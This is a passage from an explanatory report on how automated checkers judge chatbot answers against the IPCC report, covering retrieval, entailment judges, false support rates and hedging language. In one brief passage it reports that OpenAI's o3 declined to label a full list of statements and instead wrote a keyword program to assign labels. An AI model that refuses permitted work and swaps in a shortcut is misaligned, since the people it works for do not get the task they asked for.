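A program can catch some of these mismatches by comparing the scenario, dates, baseline and place in the claim with those recorded for the passage. If the claim names no scenario, as in the original sea-level answer, the search should return the figures for every scenario. Otherwise the verdict will depend on which range comes first.

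### Searching several collections

Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models*, describe Climinator, which searches four collections separately. A journal version followed as *Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models* (Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025). Each collection has its own "advocate", a copy of GPT-4 that receives passages from that collection and gives a verdict with reasons:

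- The IPCC advocate uses the summaries, technical summaries and chapters of the Sixth Assessment Report, along with the Synthesis Report.
- The WMO advocate uses five reports from the World Meteorological Organization.
- A third advocate uses 290,000 abstracts of papers on climate change.
- A fourth uses 190,000 abstracts by scientists on a Reuters list of the most influential climate researchers.

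A "mediator" model combines the verdicts and can question the advocates when they disagree. Its instructions are to prefer an advocate that found specific evidence to one that found none, so one collection can fill a gap in another. The instructions also rank the IPCC above the general abstracts, but they don't distinguish between the layers of the IPCC report.

In the January 2024 version of the paper, Climinator agreed with the scientists who review claims for the website Climate Feedback on 97% of 170 claims, after Leippold and colleagues reduced every verdict to "correct" or "incorrect". Judging from the paper's figures, the scientists' verdict was "incorrect" for 156 of those claims, so a program that labeled every claim "incorrect" would have scored 92%. GPT-4 without any search scored 94%.

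The search made a clearer difference when the verdicts had seven categories. Climinator then scored 63%, the IPCC advocate by itself 59% and GPT-4 without a search 49%, so the IPCC report alone was enough for most of the improvement. The developers' blog post, *Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate*, describes, without giving figures, a similar advantage over the newer GPT-4o on claims about regional temperatures, where GPT-4o tended to give generic statements and the advocates could cite specific passages.

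One of Climinator's mistakes shows how passages on the right subject can still mislead. The claim was that the Amazon is close to a tipping point at which rainforest turns into savannah. The Climate Feedback scientists called it imprecise, partly because the study behind it didn't suggest that the change was so close. The advocate with the Reuters scientists' abstracts got search results on the forest's declining ability to absorb carbon, on droughts and on a new highway, as well as a paper about savannah turning into forest. It concluded that the claim was "mostly accurate", and so did Climinator.

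### A closed reference or the open web

A checker could also search the web, which covers far more subjects and more recent events. Mullinor cites a 2021 system that used Google to search 55 websites its developers considered credible. That system found evidence for 98.1% of its test claims, compared with 78% in Mullinor's first test of the IPCC report. Mullinor warns against comparing the two directly, because it isn't clear what the earlier team counted as valid evidence or which claims they used. Still, a larger source should settle more claims, particularly on subjects outside climate science. Mullinor's complete system scored 0.9 on a small set of scientific claims but 0.6 on political ones, on a scale that gives 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for none and −1 for a wrong one.

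Bhatia and colleagues compared their 123,000 passages from climate documents with 21 million from Wikipedia. With the same vector search, their model correctly labelled 80% of claims as true or false using Wikipedia and 77% using the climate documents. Wikipedia's small advantage may be due to the test set, CLIMATE-FEVER, whose evidence came from Wikipedia.

Searching a closed reference is much easier to reproduce than searching Google. Anyone with the same passages, encoder and settings should get the same results next year. Google's results change as websites and its ranking system change, so a later check of the same claim may find different pages and reach a different verdict. Saving the pages lets other people review the old verdict, but they can't repeat the search.

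If a checker uses web sources to judge claims that the IPCC report doesn't settle, it should label those verdicts separately, because they don't show what the IPCC supports.

### From a failed search to a wrong verdict

When a search finds nothing useful, a careful judge model will say that the reference doesn't settle the claim. The effect on a score can be large, as Leippold and colleagues found with 163 claims from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths:

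| System | Claims with a verdict | Accuracy on those claims | Accuracy if no verdict counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC advocate | 133 | 97.0% | 79.1% |
| WMO advocate | 83 | 98.8% | 50.3% |
| Climinator | 162 | 99.4% | 98.8% |

The WMO advocate was almost always right when it had evidence, but it found too little in its five reports to give a verdict on about half the claims. (GPT-4 derived the labels used as correct answers from the website's explanations, so these labels are less reliable than verdicts written by scientists.) Some verdicts may be missing because the search failed to find the relevant passage, not because the reports lacked one. Many of these claims were short and vague, such as "We are heading into an ice age", so Leippold and colleagues added a sentence telling the system that the claim was about climate change.

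If "not settled" counts against the answer, as it does in factual precision, the model that wrote the answer loses marks for the checker's failure to find the right passage. Weak evidence can cause the opposite error. When an abstract in ClimateCheck had too little information to settle a claim, ClimateSense labelled it as support 27% of the time, and another team's system did so 48% of the time. A search that always returns its five best passages, however poor, gives the judge model five chances to make this mistake.

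To limit errors, Mullinor's system retrieves five sentences and gives a verdict only if at least one supports or refutes the claim and no two disagree. On 50 claims from the social network X, the best version gave 38 correct verdicts and two wrong ones, and gave no verdict on the other ten. Mullinor tried eight versions on the same 50 claims, so the best one would probably do slightly worse on new claims.

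### Measuring the search separately

The Climate Feedback scientists accepted a claim that sea level could rise by six or seven feet by 2100, but Climinator rejected it. B.5.3 doesn't rule out a rise of six feet (1.83 m) under very high emissions, and that paragraph was in Climinator's IPCC collection. The search may have missed it, or an advocate may have received it and dismissed it because the instructions warn against treating extreme projections as the consensus. The paper doesn't report which happened, and we can't tell from the final verdict.

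Researchers need to test the search and the judge model separately. To test the search, people mark the passages in the reference that bear on each test claim and count how many of them the program returns. To test the judge model, they supply the right passages, so any wrong verdict must come from how the model reads the evidence. *Retrieval augmented scientific claim verification* describes CliVER, a system that checks health claims against clinical trials. Its developers tested it in an "oracle" setting, the usual name for a test where the evidence is supplied, and in an "open" setting, where the system has to search for it.

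Suppose the search finds the right passage for 80% of claims, and the judge model is right about 90% of those. If the checker gets the remaining 20% of claims wrong, its overall accuracy is 72%. A perfect judge would raise this to 80%, while a perfect search would raise it to 90%, so the developers should work on the search first.

A checker can also score well overall despite a poor search, because its language model may judge a claim correctly without the retrieved passages. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, a model with no passages was right about 75% of the claims, only two percentage points less than with the climate documents. Mullinor's system correctly rejected a post calling climate change a hoax, but it relied on a sentence about political and economic interests funding misinformation, which explains why people spread such claims but doesn't show that the climate is changing.

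Marking the right passages is difficult in a large collection because nobody can read 394,269 abstracts for every claim. One ClimateCheck team came last after finding only 9% of the marked abstracts, but nobody had judged about four in five of the abstracts it returned. When Abu Ahmad and colleagues used a program to estimate the quality of the unjudged abstracts, the same team came first. The estimate probably favors this team, since it counts only the best unjudged abstract for each claim and this team had about twice as many to choose from as the others. A sounder remedy is for people to judge the new passages each system finds and mark the relevant ones before anyone compares scores.

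## How does it decide whether the passage supports the claim?

Once the search has returned paragraph B.5.3, the judge has to decide whether it entails the claim, meaning that a reader who accepts the paragraph would also accept the claim. Under linguists' strict definition, one sentence entails another only if the second is true in every situation where the first is. Researchers in language processing use a looser definition (Poliak, 2020, *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*). In the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, a 2005 competition, annotators also accepted conclusions that were very probable but not completely certain.

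In one of Poliak's examples, a report that a team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries entails that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults. A logician might object that some people could have given two interviews, but an ordinary reader wouldn't. In another, the sentence "Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany" does not entail that Becker is a Wimbledon champion. He did win Wimbledon, but a reader couldn't learn that from the sentence.

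Researchers first wrote such examples by hand. FraCaS, a collection from the 1990s, has only about 350. SNLI (2015) has more than half a million, because its developers paid crowd workers to read a photo caption and write one sentence that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. That was enough to train large models, but the workers' habits made many of the labels guessable from their sentences alone. Poliak reports that a model that saw only these sentences, without the captions, was right twice as often as one that always guessed the most common label.

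In the early challenges, programs only had to decide whether the first text entailed the second. In the fourth and fifth, they also had to identify contradictions, according to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019). This gives the three verdicts that many fact-checking programs use: the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, B.5.3 supports the claim that the sea will keep rising until 2100, contradicts the claim that it will fall, and doesn't settle whether coastal houses will lose value. Many tools, including the one Thulke and colleagues used, merge the last two verdicts into "unsupported", which hides how many claims the reference contradicts.

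### Classifiers and prompted models

One kind of judge is a classifier, a small model trained on pairs of passages and claims labeled with the correct verdicts. It takes one pair and outputs either a probability for each verdict or a single score for "supported", with no explanation.

A search usually returns several passages, so the program has to combine their probabilities. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, ran a classifier on five sentences per claim, one at a time. They weighted each sentence's probabilities by its relevance score from the search, added them up and calculated

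support share = *S* ÷ (*S* + *C*)

where *S* is the total for support and *C* the total for contradiction. A share of at least 0.52 meant "supported", and a share of 0.48 or less meant "contradicted". They left out the probability that a sentence is neutral, so that four irrelevant sentences couldn't outweigh one good one. But if all five sentences are irrelevant, each with a 3% chance of support and a 1% chance of contradiction, the share is 0.75 and the claim passes.

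The other kind of judge is a general language model with a prompt. It receives instructions, the claim and the passages, and returns a word or a short structured reply. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) includes the instructions used for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The model should answer "supported" only if the evidence states or directly entails every materially important part of the claim. A missing part, a wrong number or name, or an added cause is enough for "not supported". The model must use only the evidence supplied and reply with one word. Changing these instructions makes the judge stricter or more lenient without retraining.

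Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues gave three small general models the same five sentences that the classifier received. On 2,035 scientific claims, the general models had F1 scores of 64% to 79%, averaged over the three verdicts, while the classifier scored 32%. The general models could read all five sentences together, which helps when the evidence is spread out, but the classifier's formula probably explains much of the gap. The formula returns "not settled" only when the share falls between 0.48 and 0.52, and "not settled" was the right verdict for half the claims.

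### MiniCheck and what came after it

In 2024 a classifier called MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at this task. GPT-4 wrote much of its training data (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024). For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that established the fact together but not separately. If the fact was that a museum opened in 1932, the sentences might be "The bridge was finished in 1932" and "The museum opened in the same year as the bridge." GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both pieces of information and another that left one out. The two documents look much alike, but only the first supports the claim, so the classifier has to learn to check every piece.

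MiniCheck gives each passage and claim pair a score between 0 and 1, and counts the claim as supported if the score is above 0.5. Tang and colleagues trained it on 14,000 synthetic examples, some of them built from real documents, and 21,000 examples from an older entailment collection.

The MiniCheck paper also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten existing datasets. Each item has a document, a claim (usually written by a language model), and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The overall score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets. GPT-4 scored 75.3% and the best version of MiniCheck 74.7%. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with MiniCheck.

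The benchmark has since gained an eleventh dataset, and "decision models" now hold the top five places on its public leaderboard. These models choose from a fixed set of answers to a question and give a probability for their choice, but write no text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best of them, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5% in November 2026, the same as Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which they sell. Their system questions up to three models about each claim and counts evidence against the claim only when two agree. On a tenth of the test claims, the whole system scored 80.0%, while one of its three models, an unnamed general model, scored 79.6% by itself. The difference could be due to chance.

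The new dataset makes progress since 2024 look larger than it is, because it is easier for these systems than most of the others and raises the average. On the original ten datasets, the best of these scores is about 78.7%, only three or four points above GPT-4's in 2024. Errors in the human labels may account for part of the remaining gap. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions about their own fields, the leading systems all score around 60%, while guessing would score 50%.

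### Where strict and lenient judges disagree

Two judges can give very different results for the same claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) describes a check of 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool, in which MiniCheck marked 28.8% as unsupported and a prompted model marked 11.0%. One may have made more mistakes, but judges can also differ in strictness. A strict judge passes only what the passage states or clearly implies, while a lenient one passes whatever a cooperative reader would consider a fair account of it.

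Numbers are a common cause of disagreement. For very high emissions, B.5.3 gives a likely sea level rise of 0.63–1.01 m by 2100. If an answer says 0.8 m, a lenient judge passes it because the figure is inside the range. A strict judge calls the claim unsettled, because a single figure is more precise than the IPCC's projected range. A vaguer claim, that the rise will probably be at least 0.6 m, should satisfy both. If the answer says 1.1 m, only a lenient judge might excuse the extra nine centimetres. Even a strict judge shouldn't call 1.1 m contradicted, though, since the IPCC doesn't rule out a rise approaching 2 m.

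"About 1 metre" is harder, because the judge has to decide how much "about" allows. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes setting the rule in advance. A figure can match exactly, match after rounding, or fall within a tolerance that applies only if the writer used a word such as "about". With a tolerance of 10%, "about 1 metre" means 0.9–1.1 m. A lenient judge passes the claim because this overlaps the range for very high emissions, while a strict judge rejects it because nearly half of it is above that range. If the answer measures the rise from 1900, the range is 0.79–1.17 m, which contains all of 0.9–1.1 m, so both judges should pass the claim.

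A model without an explicit rule may apply an unreasonable one. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 often called claims false if they contained any rounding, until the researchers changed the prompt to allow small differences.

The original sea-level claim drops the emissions scenario, which is a more serious problem than rounding. A lenient judge passes the claim because one of the four scenarios allows a rise of about a metre, while a strict judge rejects it because the likely ranges for the other three end well below that. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) uses a finer, five-level scale based on how much repair a claim needs. At level 2, the claim omits a detail that would hardly change the message. At level 3, it omits an important condition, but restoring it makes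 the claim defensible. At level 5, the whole message needs replacing. The sea-level claim seems to belong at level 3, because adding "under very high emissions" would largely repair it.

Some answers claim a cause when the passage reports only a correlation. For example, a guideline may report that high blood pressure is more common among people who sleep badly, and an answer may state that bad sleep raises blood pressure. A lenient judge might accept this as a natural reading. A strict judge calls it unsettled, because high blood pressure might disturb sleep, or stress might cause both. Similarly, the sea-level answer explains that warming expands seawater and melts ice. A strict judge would not accept a passage that reports only rising temperatures and rising seas as support for that explanation, though the IPCC report does state the causes elsewhere.

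Other claims need two passages. An answer might state that under very high emissions the sea will probably rise at least three times as much by 2100 as it did between 1901 and 2018. Paragraph A.1.7 gives 0.20 m for the earlier period, and three times that is 0.60 m, just below the range in B.5.3. Neither paragraph supports the claim alone. MiniCheck would probably reject it if given the paragraphs as separate documents, because it checks the claim against each document in turn and passes it only if one of them is sufficient. A lenient judge that reads both paragraphs would do the arithmetic and pass the claim. A very strict judge might still reject the claim because the report doesn't make the comparison.

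Finally, a claim can be partly right. Under do Rosario and Atef's instructions, the judge rejects such a claim if any important part lacks support, and *SciLens* (2026) applies a similar rule, whereas a lenient judge passes the claim if its main point is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how much this matters. They had 14 models answer clinical questions from four guidelines and back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. A judge model then decided whether the quotations supported the claims fully, partly or not at all.

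| Model | Claims with at least partial support | Claims with full support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 37.1% |

The two models look equal under a lenient reading, but GPT-5.4 is far ahead under a strict one. Claude Opus 5's figure was low mostly because it quoted too little, not because most of its claims were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections it had read for better quotations, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%.

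A strict checker can also reject claims that the passage supports. On WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted 71% of the supported claims, while one of its component models alone accepted 88%. In a sample of its errors, the system had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or refused to pass a claim because of a trivial missing detail. For a reference assessment, it seems sensible to be strict about scenarios, dates, baselines and causes, because changing them changes the finding, and lenient about wording and ordinary rounding.

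### From verdicts to a score

Factual precision, the share of checkable claims that are supported, counts all errors equally. If 19 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, it scores 95%, whether the remaining claim is a wrong year for an IPCC report or a ten-metre sea-level rise by 2100. Hobbs and Hinson make a similar point about summaries of clinical trials, where one wrong dose can make an otherwise accurate document misleading. Averaging over hundreds of answers makes such an error even harder to see.

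It therefore helps to report the share of answers that contain no unsupported claims. This share can be low even when precision is high. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of being fully supported (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models lists of claims and asked them to write texts without adding any others. In two of the tasks, the models could leave out claims they didn't need, but none of the existing models tested, including GPT-4o, kept more than 70% of its texts free of unsupported claims. In six other tasks, the models also had to include every claim on the list, and none of them met both requirements in more than 30% of its texts.

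Checking only some of the claims makes a single serious error easier to miss. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) examines audits that check a random sample of claims and pass the whole text if every claim in the sample is supported. If one of *n* claims is false and the audit samples *b* of them, the chance of missing the false claim is 1 − *b*/*n*. An audit that samples five claims would miss it half the time in a text with ten claims, and 94% of the time in a text with 80.

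A better report would give the factual precision, list the contradicted claims separately and state how serious each one is. The five-level scale for missing conditions could be adapted to rate seriousness, though someone would have to check that different judges assign the same levels.

### The false support rate

The judge's own errors also affect the score. The more dangerous kind is passing an unsupported claim, because readers then see a false or invented statement with a mark of approval. The false support rate measures how often this happens:

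false support rate = unsupported claims that the judge passes ÷ all unsupported claims

The false support rate is the share of unsupported claims that the judge accepts. *EAVer* (2026) uses this name, and Do Rosario and Atef call the same quantity the false-verification rate. It should be reported separately because balanced accuracy can hide it. In their test, GPT-6 Astra and a decision model called Jev had almost the same balanced accuracy, but Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev 23%. Researchers should also report the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, since a judge that rejects everything has a false support rate of zero.

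The two rates together determine how much a judge distorts comparisons between models. For example, a judge might accept 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. If 90% of one model's claims are supported, the judge will accept 84% of that model's claims (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%). If 60% of another model's claims are supported, the judge will accept 66%, making that model look better than it is. The real difference of 30 points between the models shrinks to 18.

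Judges make this mistake partly because they draw on facts remembered from training. A model that knows Boris Becker won Wimbledon may pass the claim after reading only that Becker played tennis. It might also pass "about 1 metre" of sea-level rise after reading a passage on Arctic sea ice, because that figure appeared many times in its training data. The claims usually come from another language model trained on similar text, so the judge will often find them plausible too. *MARCH* (2026) makes the related argument that verifiers tend to check whether a text is coherent instead of whether the source supports it.

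In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed evidence to test whether a model's verdict depended on it. The model received a claim and a set of sentences, gave a verdict and cited the sentences it relied on. Deng and colleagues then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. A model that relied on the evidence would soon answer that it had too little information.

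On Climate-FEVER, a small Llama model kept 63% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 27% after the fourth. GPT-4o-mini kept 25% and then 3%. The results after one deletion are hard to interpret because the remaining sentences may still have supported the right verdict. That is much less likely after four deletions, so Llama was probably answering from memory in many cases and GPT-4o-mini in only a few.

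Ordinary training made the problem worse. After Deng and colleagues trained the Llama model on claims with their evidence, its accuracy on Climate-FEVER rose from 69% to 84%, but it kept 92% of that accuracy after four deletions. None of the training examples had "not enough information" as the correct answer. When they added copies of the examples with the evidence removed and that answer marked as correct, the model kept only 4% of its accuracy after one deletion. Its accuracy before any deletions was 75%, lower than with ordinary training, perhaps because it could no longer rely on remembered information.

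These were fairly small models, but larger ones also accept claims they shouldn't. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked whether numbers in papers written by AI agents could be traced to their sources. It accepted 19 of the 53 that couldn't, and all 19 were attributed to the wrong source. A strict program that compared the exact words accepted seven of the 53. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable, but those were only about half of all the traceable numbers, so people would still have to check many of the rest.

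## Can a checker tell whether an answer states the right degree of certainty?

A judge can approve every figure in an answer and still miss that the answer sounds much more certain than the experts are. The sea-level answer gave a figure of 1 metre and added, "Scientists are certain of this." The IPCC reports its degree of certainty in calibrated language, so the reference contains the information needed to test that sentence, but a program has to interpret it correctly.

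### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defined two scales of terms for certainty, confidence and likelihood. The Sixth Assessment Report uses the same terms.

Confidence describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but no formula connects them, so two teams could choose different levels for the same pair of ratings. Authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern.

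Likelihood describes how probable an outcome is:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence describes how strong the grounds for a finding are, not how probable it is, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean a 50% chance. Readers can assume that confidence is high or very high when a likelihood appears without a confidence level. B.5.3 gives both. Under very high emissions, sea level has at least about a two-in-three chance of rising by 0.63–1.01 m, and "medium confidence" means that the grounds for this estimate are weaker than usual.

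Some findings have no label because the evidence is overwhelming. For example, Allan and colleagues use the word "unequivocal", which is on neither scale, for the finding that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. A checker therefore shouldn't treat a missing label as a sign of doubt.

### Right content, wrong certainty

The IPCC is nearly certain only that sea level will keep rising, so "Scientists are certain of this" is wrong when it follows a figure for the amount, even a correct one. If the model had named the very high emissions scenario and given the range of 0.63–1.01 m, every number would have matched B.5.3, but the answer would still have presented a likely range with medium confidence as a certainty.

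Understatement is harder for an entailment judge to catch. "The sea may keep rising this century" follows from the finding that it is virtually certain to keep rising, so the judge should pass it. But a reader could easily conclude that scientists haven't settled the question.

An answer can also confuse the two scales, confidence and probability. B.5.3 gives low confidence to a rise approaching 2 m by 2100, which is a judgement about the evidence. An answer that says scientists consider this rise very unlikely turns that judgement into a probability that B.5.3 doesn't give. To catch such errors, a checker needs to compare certainty separately from content.

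### Predicting the experts' confidence

Most experiments on this subject have tested a narrower skill, whether a model can guess the label that the experts gave a statement. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *CLIMATEX*, collected 8,094 sentences from the three main volumes of the Sixth Assessment Report, each ending with a level of confidence in brackets. They removed the labels from 300 of them and asked three models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. (Statements with very low confidence are almost absent from the finished reports.)

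GPT-4 chose correctly 44.3% of the time, or 47.0% when it was first given four labelled examples. Three people without climate expertise scored 36.3%, and random guessing would score about 25%. All three models tended to overrate statements with low or medium confidence. This is partly because of the test's design, since any wrong label for a low-confidence statement must be too high.

The models may also have memorized some of the labels. The physical-science volume came out before GPT-3.5's training data ended, and the models were about twice as good at telling the levels apart in that volume as in the two later ones. But the volumes cover different subjects, which could explain part of the difference.

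Lu (2025), in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, also gave models the evidence behind each statement. Lu took sections of the Sixth Assessment Report that ended with a conclusion and paired each conclusion with the paragraphs before it, producing 612 examples with low, medium or high confidence. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a control test, the models received the conclusion and the name of its section but not the evidence.

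| Model | Correct with the evidence | Correct without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |

The evidence clearly helped, so the models weren't relying only on memory, although Lu accepts that the test can't rule out some reliance on it. The scores are less impressive than they look, because about 55% of the conclusions had high confidence, and a program that always answered "high" would have come within three points of GPT-4o's score with the evidence. The models beat that program by much more on a version of F1 that gives each label equal weight, scoring 57–65% with the evidence compared with the program's 24%.

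### Does longer reasoning help?

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, August 2025) tested newer models on the 300 ClimateX statements. Without search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 48.7%, below the 53.7% of a small classifier trained on the other ClimateX statements. OpenAI's o3 declined to label the whole list and eventually wrote a short program that chose labels from words such as "suggest" and "very likely". The program scored 40.7%, so a model can get a fair number of labels right from the wording alone.

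They also varied how many tokens (words or parts of words) a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could write while reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with a limit of 64–192 tokens, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model also became more overconfident, with an average rating 6% above the experts' with no reasoning and 21% above it at 384 tokens.

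A second test used 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Reasoning reduced accuracy on this test from 66.9% to 62.4%.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently worsens calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches the experts'. That seems too strong, because they varied the reasoning limit for only one model, and its accuracy on the climate statements recovered at the highest limit. The early gain in accuracy was only ten statements out of 300, but the later fall, from 45.0% to 35.7%, is harder to attribute to chance.

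With online search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. The statements came from public reports, so the model could probably find many of the original sentences with their labels attached. The result therefore does little to show that the model can weigh evidence, but it is encouraging for a checker, which needs to look up what the experts concluded.

In all these tests, the model receives a finished statement and picks a label from a short list. A chatbot has to write the statement itself and choose how strongly to word it, and a good labelling score doesn't show that it can do this. The reports may also have been in the models' training data.

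Lu's second task was closer to ordinary use. The models read the evidence and wrote their own conclusions with levels of confidence, and GPT-4o graded them. Their average grades for appropriate confidence were between 4.87 and 4.98, apparently out of 5. In the first task, the same models had picked the right label for at most two thirds of the conclusions, so GPT-4o was probably a lenient grader.

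### Matching hedges

People can rate how well an answer conveys uncertainty, but a program needs a more explicit procedure. The program could extract each hedge (a word or phrase that shows how sure the writer is), map it to the IPCC's scales and compare it with the degree of certainty stated in the IPCC's finding.

Extracting hedges seems fairly easy. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used a small Gemini model to extract them from other models' answers. When they checked 300 samples by hand, the Gemini model had found every hedge, and 97% of the hedges it reported were correct. Ordinary answers would be harder, because Liu and Cohan had told the models writing the answers to use at most one hedge per sentence.

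The extractor must also keep the hedge when it rewrites a claim. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summaries of Japanese YouTube video transcripts lost conversational hedges. If the extractor shortened "the sea will probably rise" to "the sea will rise", the checker would mark the answer as overconfident because of the extractor's mistake. If the answer contains no hedge, the program should record that too, since readers may take a plain statement as certain.

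Mapping an answer's wording to a scale is harder. Words about chance, such as "probably", belong on the likelihood scale, while phrases about the evidence, such as "early studies suggest", fit the confidence scale better. "Scientists are certain" implies the top of both. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers rate the confidence of hedged sentences from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict the average ratings. The small model was typically off by about 7 points, and GPT-5 by about 14.

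An error of 7 points is too large to separate neighbouring terms reliably. If readers take a hedge to mean 85%, the program might return 78% or 92%, and only 92% is in the range for "very likely". "Scientists are certain" should score close to 100%, well above a typical "probably".

The IPCC defines "likely" as 66–100%, so a program that only checks whether a number is in that range would accept "certain" as a match. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information. If the authors chose "likely", they presumably weren't prepared to say "very likely", so a checker could reasonably treat "likely" as 66–90%.

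A checker can measure errors in stated confidence by counting levels on the confidence scale, which has no percentages. Lacombe and colleagues scored low confidence as 0 and very high as 3, so an answer that presents a medium-confidence finding as high has an error of +1. The sign shows whether the answer overstates or understates the experts' confidence. The checker should keep the two kinds of error separate because they would cancel out in an average.

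A difference of one level may not mean much. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that the terms were applied inconsistently in the previous assessment report and that the distinctions between the scales are unclear. It seems safer to flag only large mismatches, such as "certain" for a finding with medium confidence.

### What models and readers mean by a hedge

A model might use "perhaps" differently from most people but always in the same way. A checker could then translate hedges with a separate dictionary for each model. Liu and Cohan tested this idea with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They asked each model the same question several times and measured how often the new answers were consistent with the original sentence. The average across all sentences containing a given hedge showed how sure the model tended to be when it used that hedge.

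These averages didn't carry over well to other kinds of questions. For GPT-5, they were off by 11 percentage points on average on new questions from the same set and by 26 points on questions from other sets. The models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order each time largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A dictionary for each model would therefore be unreliable, and a checker should judge a hedge by what a reader would understand it to mean.

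Asking the model to rate its confidence with a number isn't a good substitute. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

The instructions a model receives also affect how it hedges. When Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini short factual questions, the confidence its wording conveyed differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points. Telling it to hedge when unsure reduced the gap to 34 points. The study compared the model's confidence with the right answers rather than with experts' confidence, but the result is a good reason to give every model the same instructions when comparing them.

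Readers don't interpret hedges consistently either. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings and kept only 12,762, mostly discarding those far from the average for their level of confidence. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others may have been honest disagreement, so the error of 7 points probably makes readers look more consistent than they are. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each hedge a range of possible meanings instead of a single number, which is more realistic, although its ratings came from language models.

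Tao and colleagues' sentences answered short factual questions, but Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people may also interpret likelihood terms differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. People might therefore take "likely" to mean a different probability in a sentence about flooding than in one about a football result.

An answer that repeats the IPCC's "likely" matches the finding exactly, but few readers will know that the term means a probability of at least 66%. Adding "at least about a two-in-three chance" would make the meaning clearer and give the checker a number to compare with the IPCC's threshold.

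## What did the asker want, and how specific must the answer be?

A chatbot could answer "How much will the sea rise by 2100?" with "It is virtually certain that the sea will keep rising." This answer doesn't give the amount the person asked for, but it would pass every check described so far because paragraph B.5.3 supports both its content and its degree of certainty.

People who type the same question may need different amounts, depending on why they asked. A student writing an essay probably wants the global average and the reason it varies with emissions. A couple buying a house by the sea want a figure for that stretch of coast, where the land may be sinking. An engineer designing a flood barrier has to plan for bad outcomes, so the rise approaching 2 m that the IPCC can't exclude may matter more than the likely range.

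A checker that only looks for support doesn't test whether the answer suits the person's purpose or how specific the answer is, meaning how many possibilities it rules out.

### Why a support score favours vague answers

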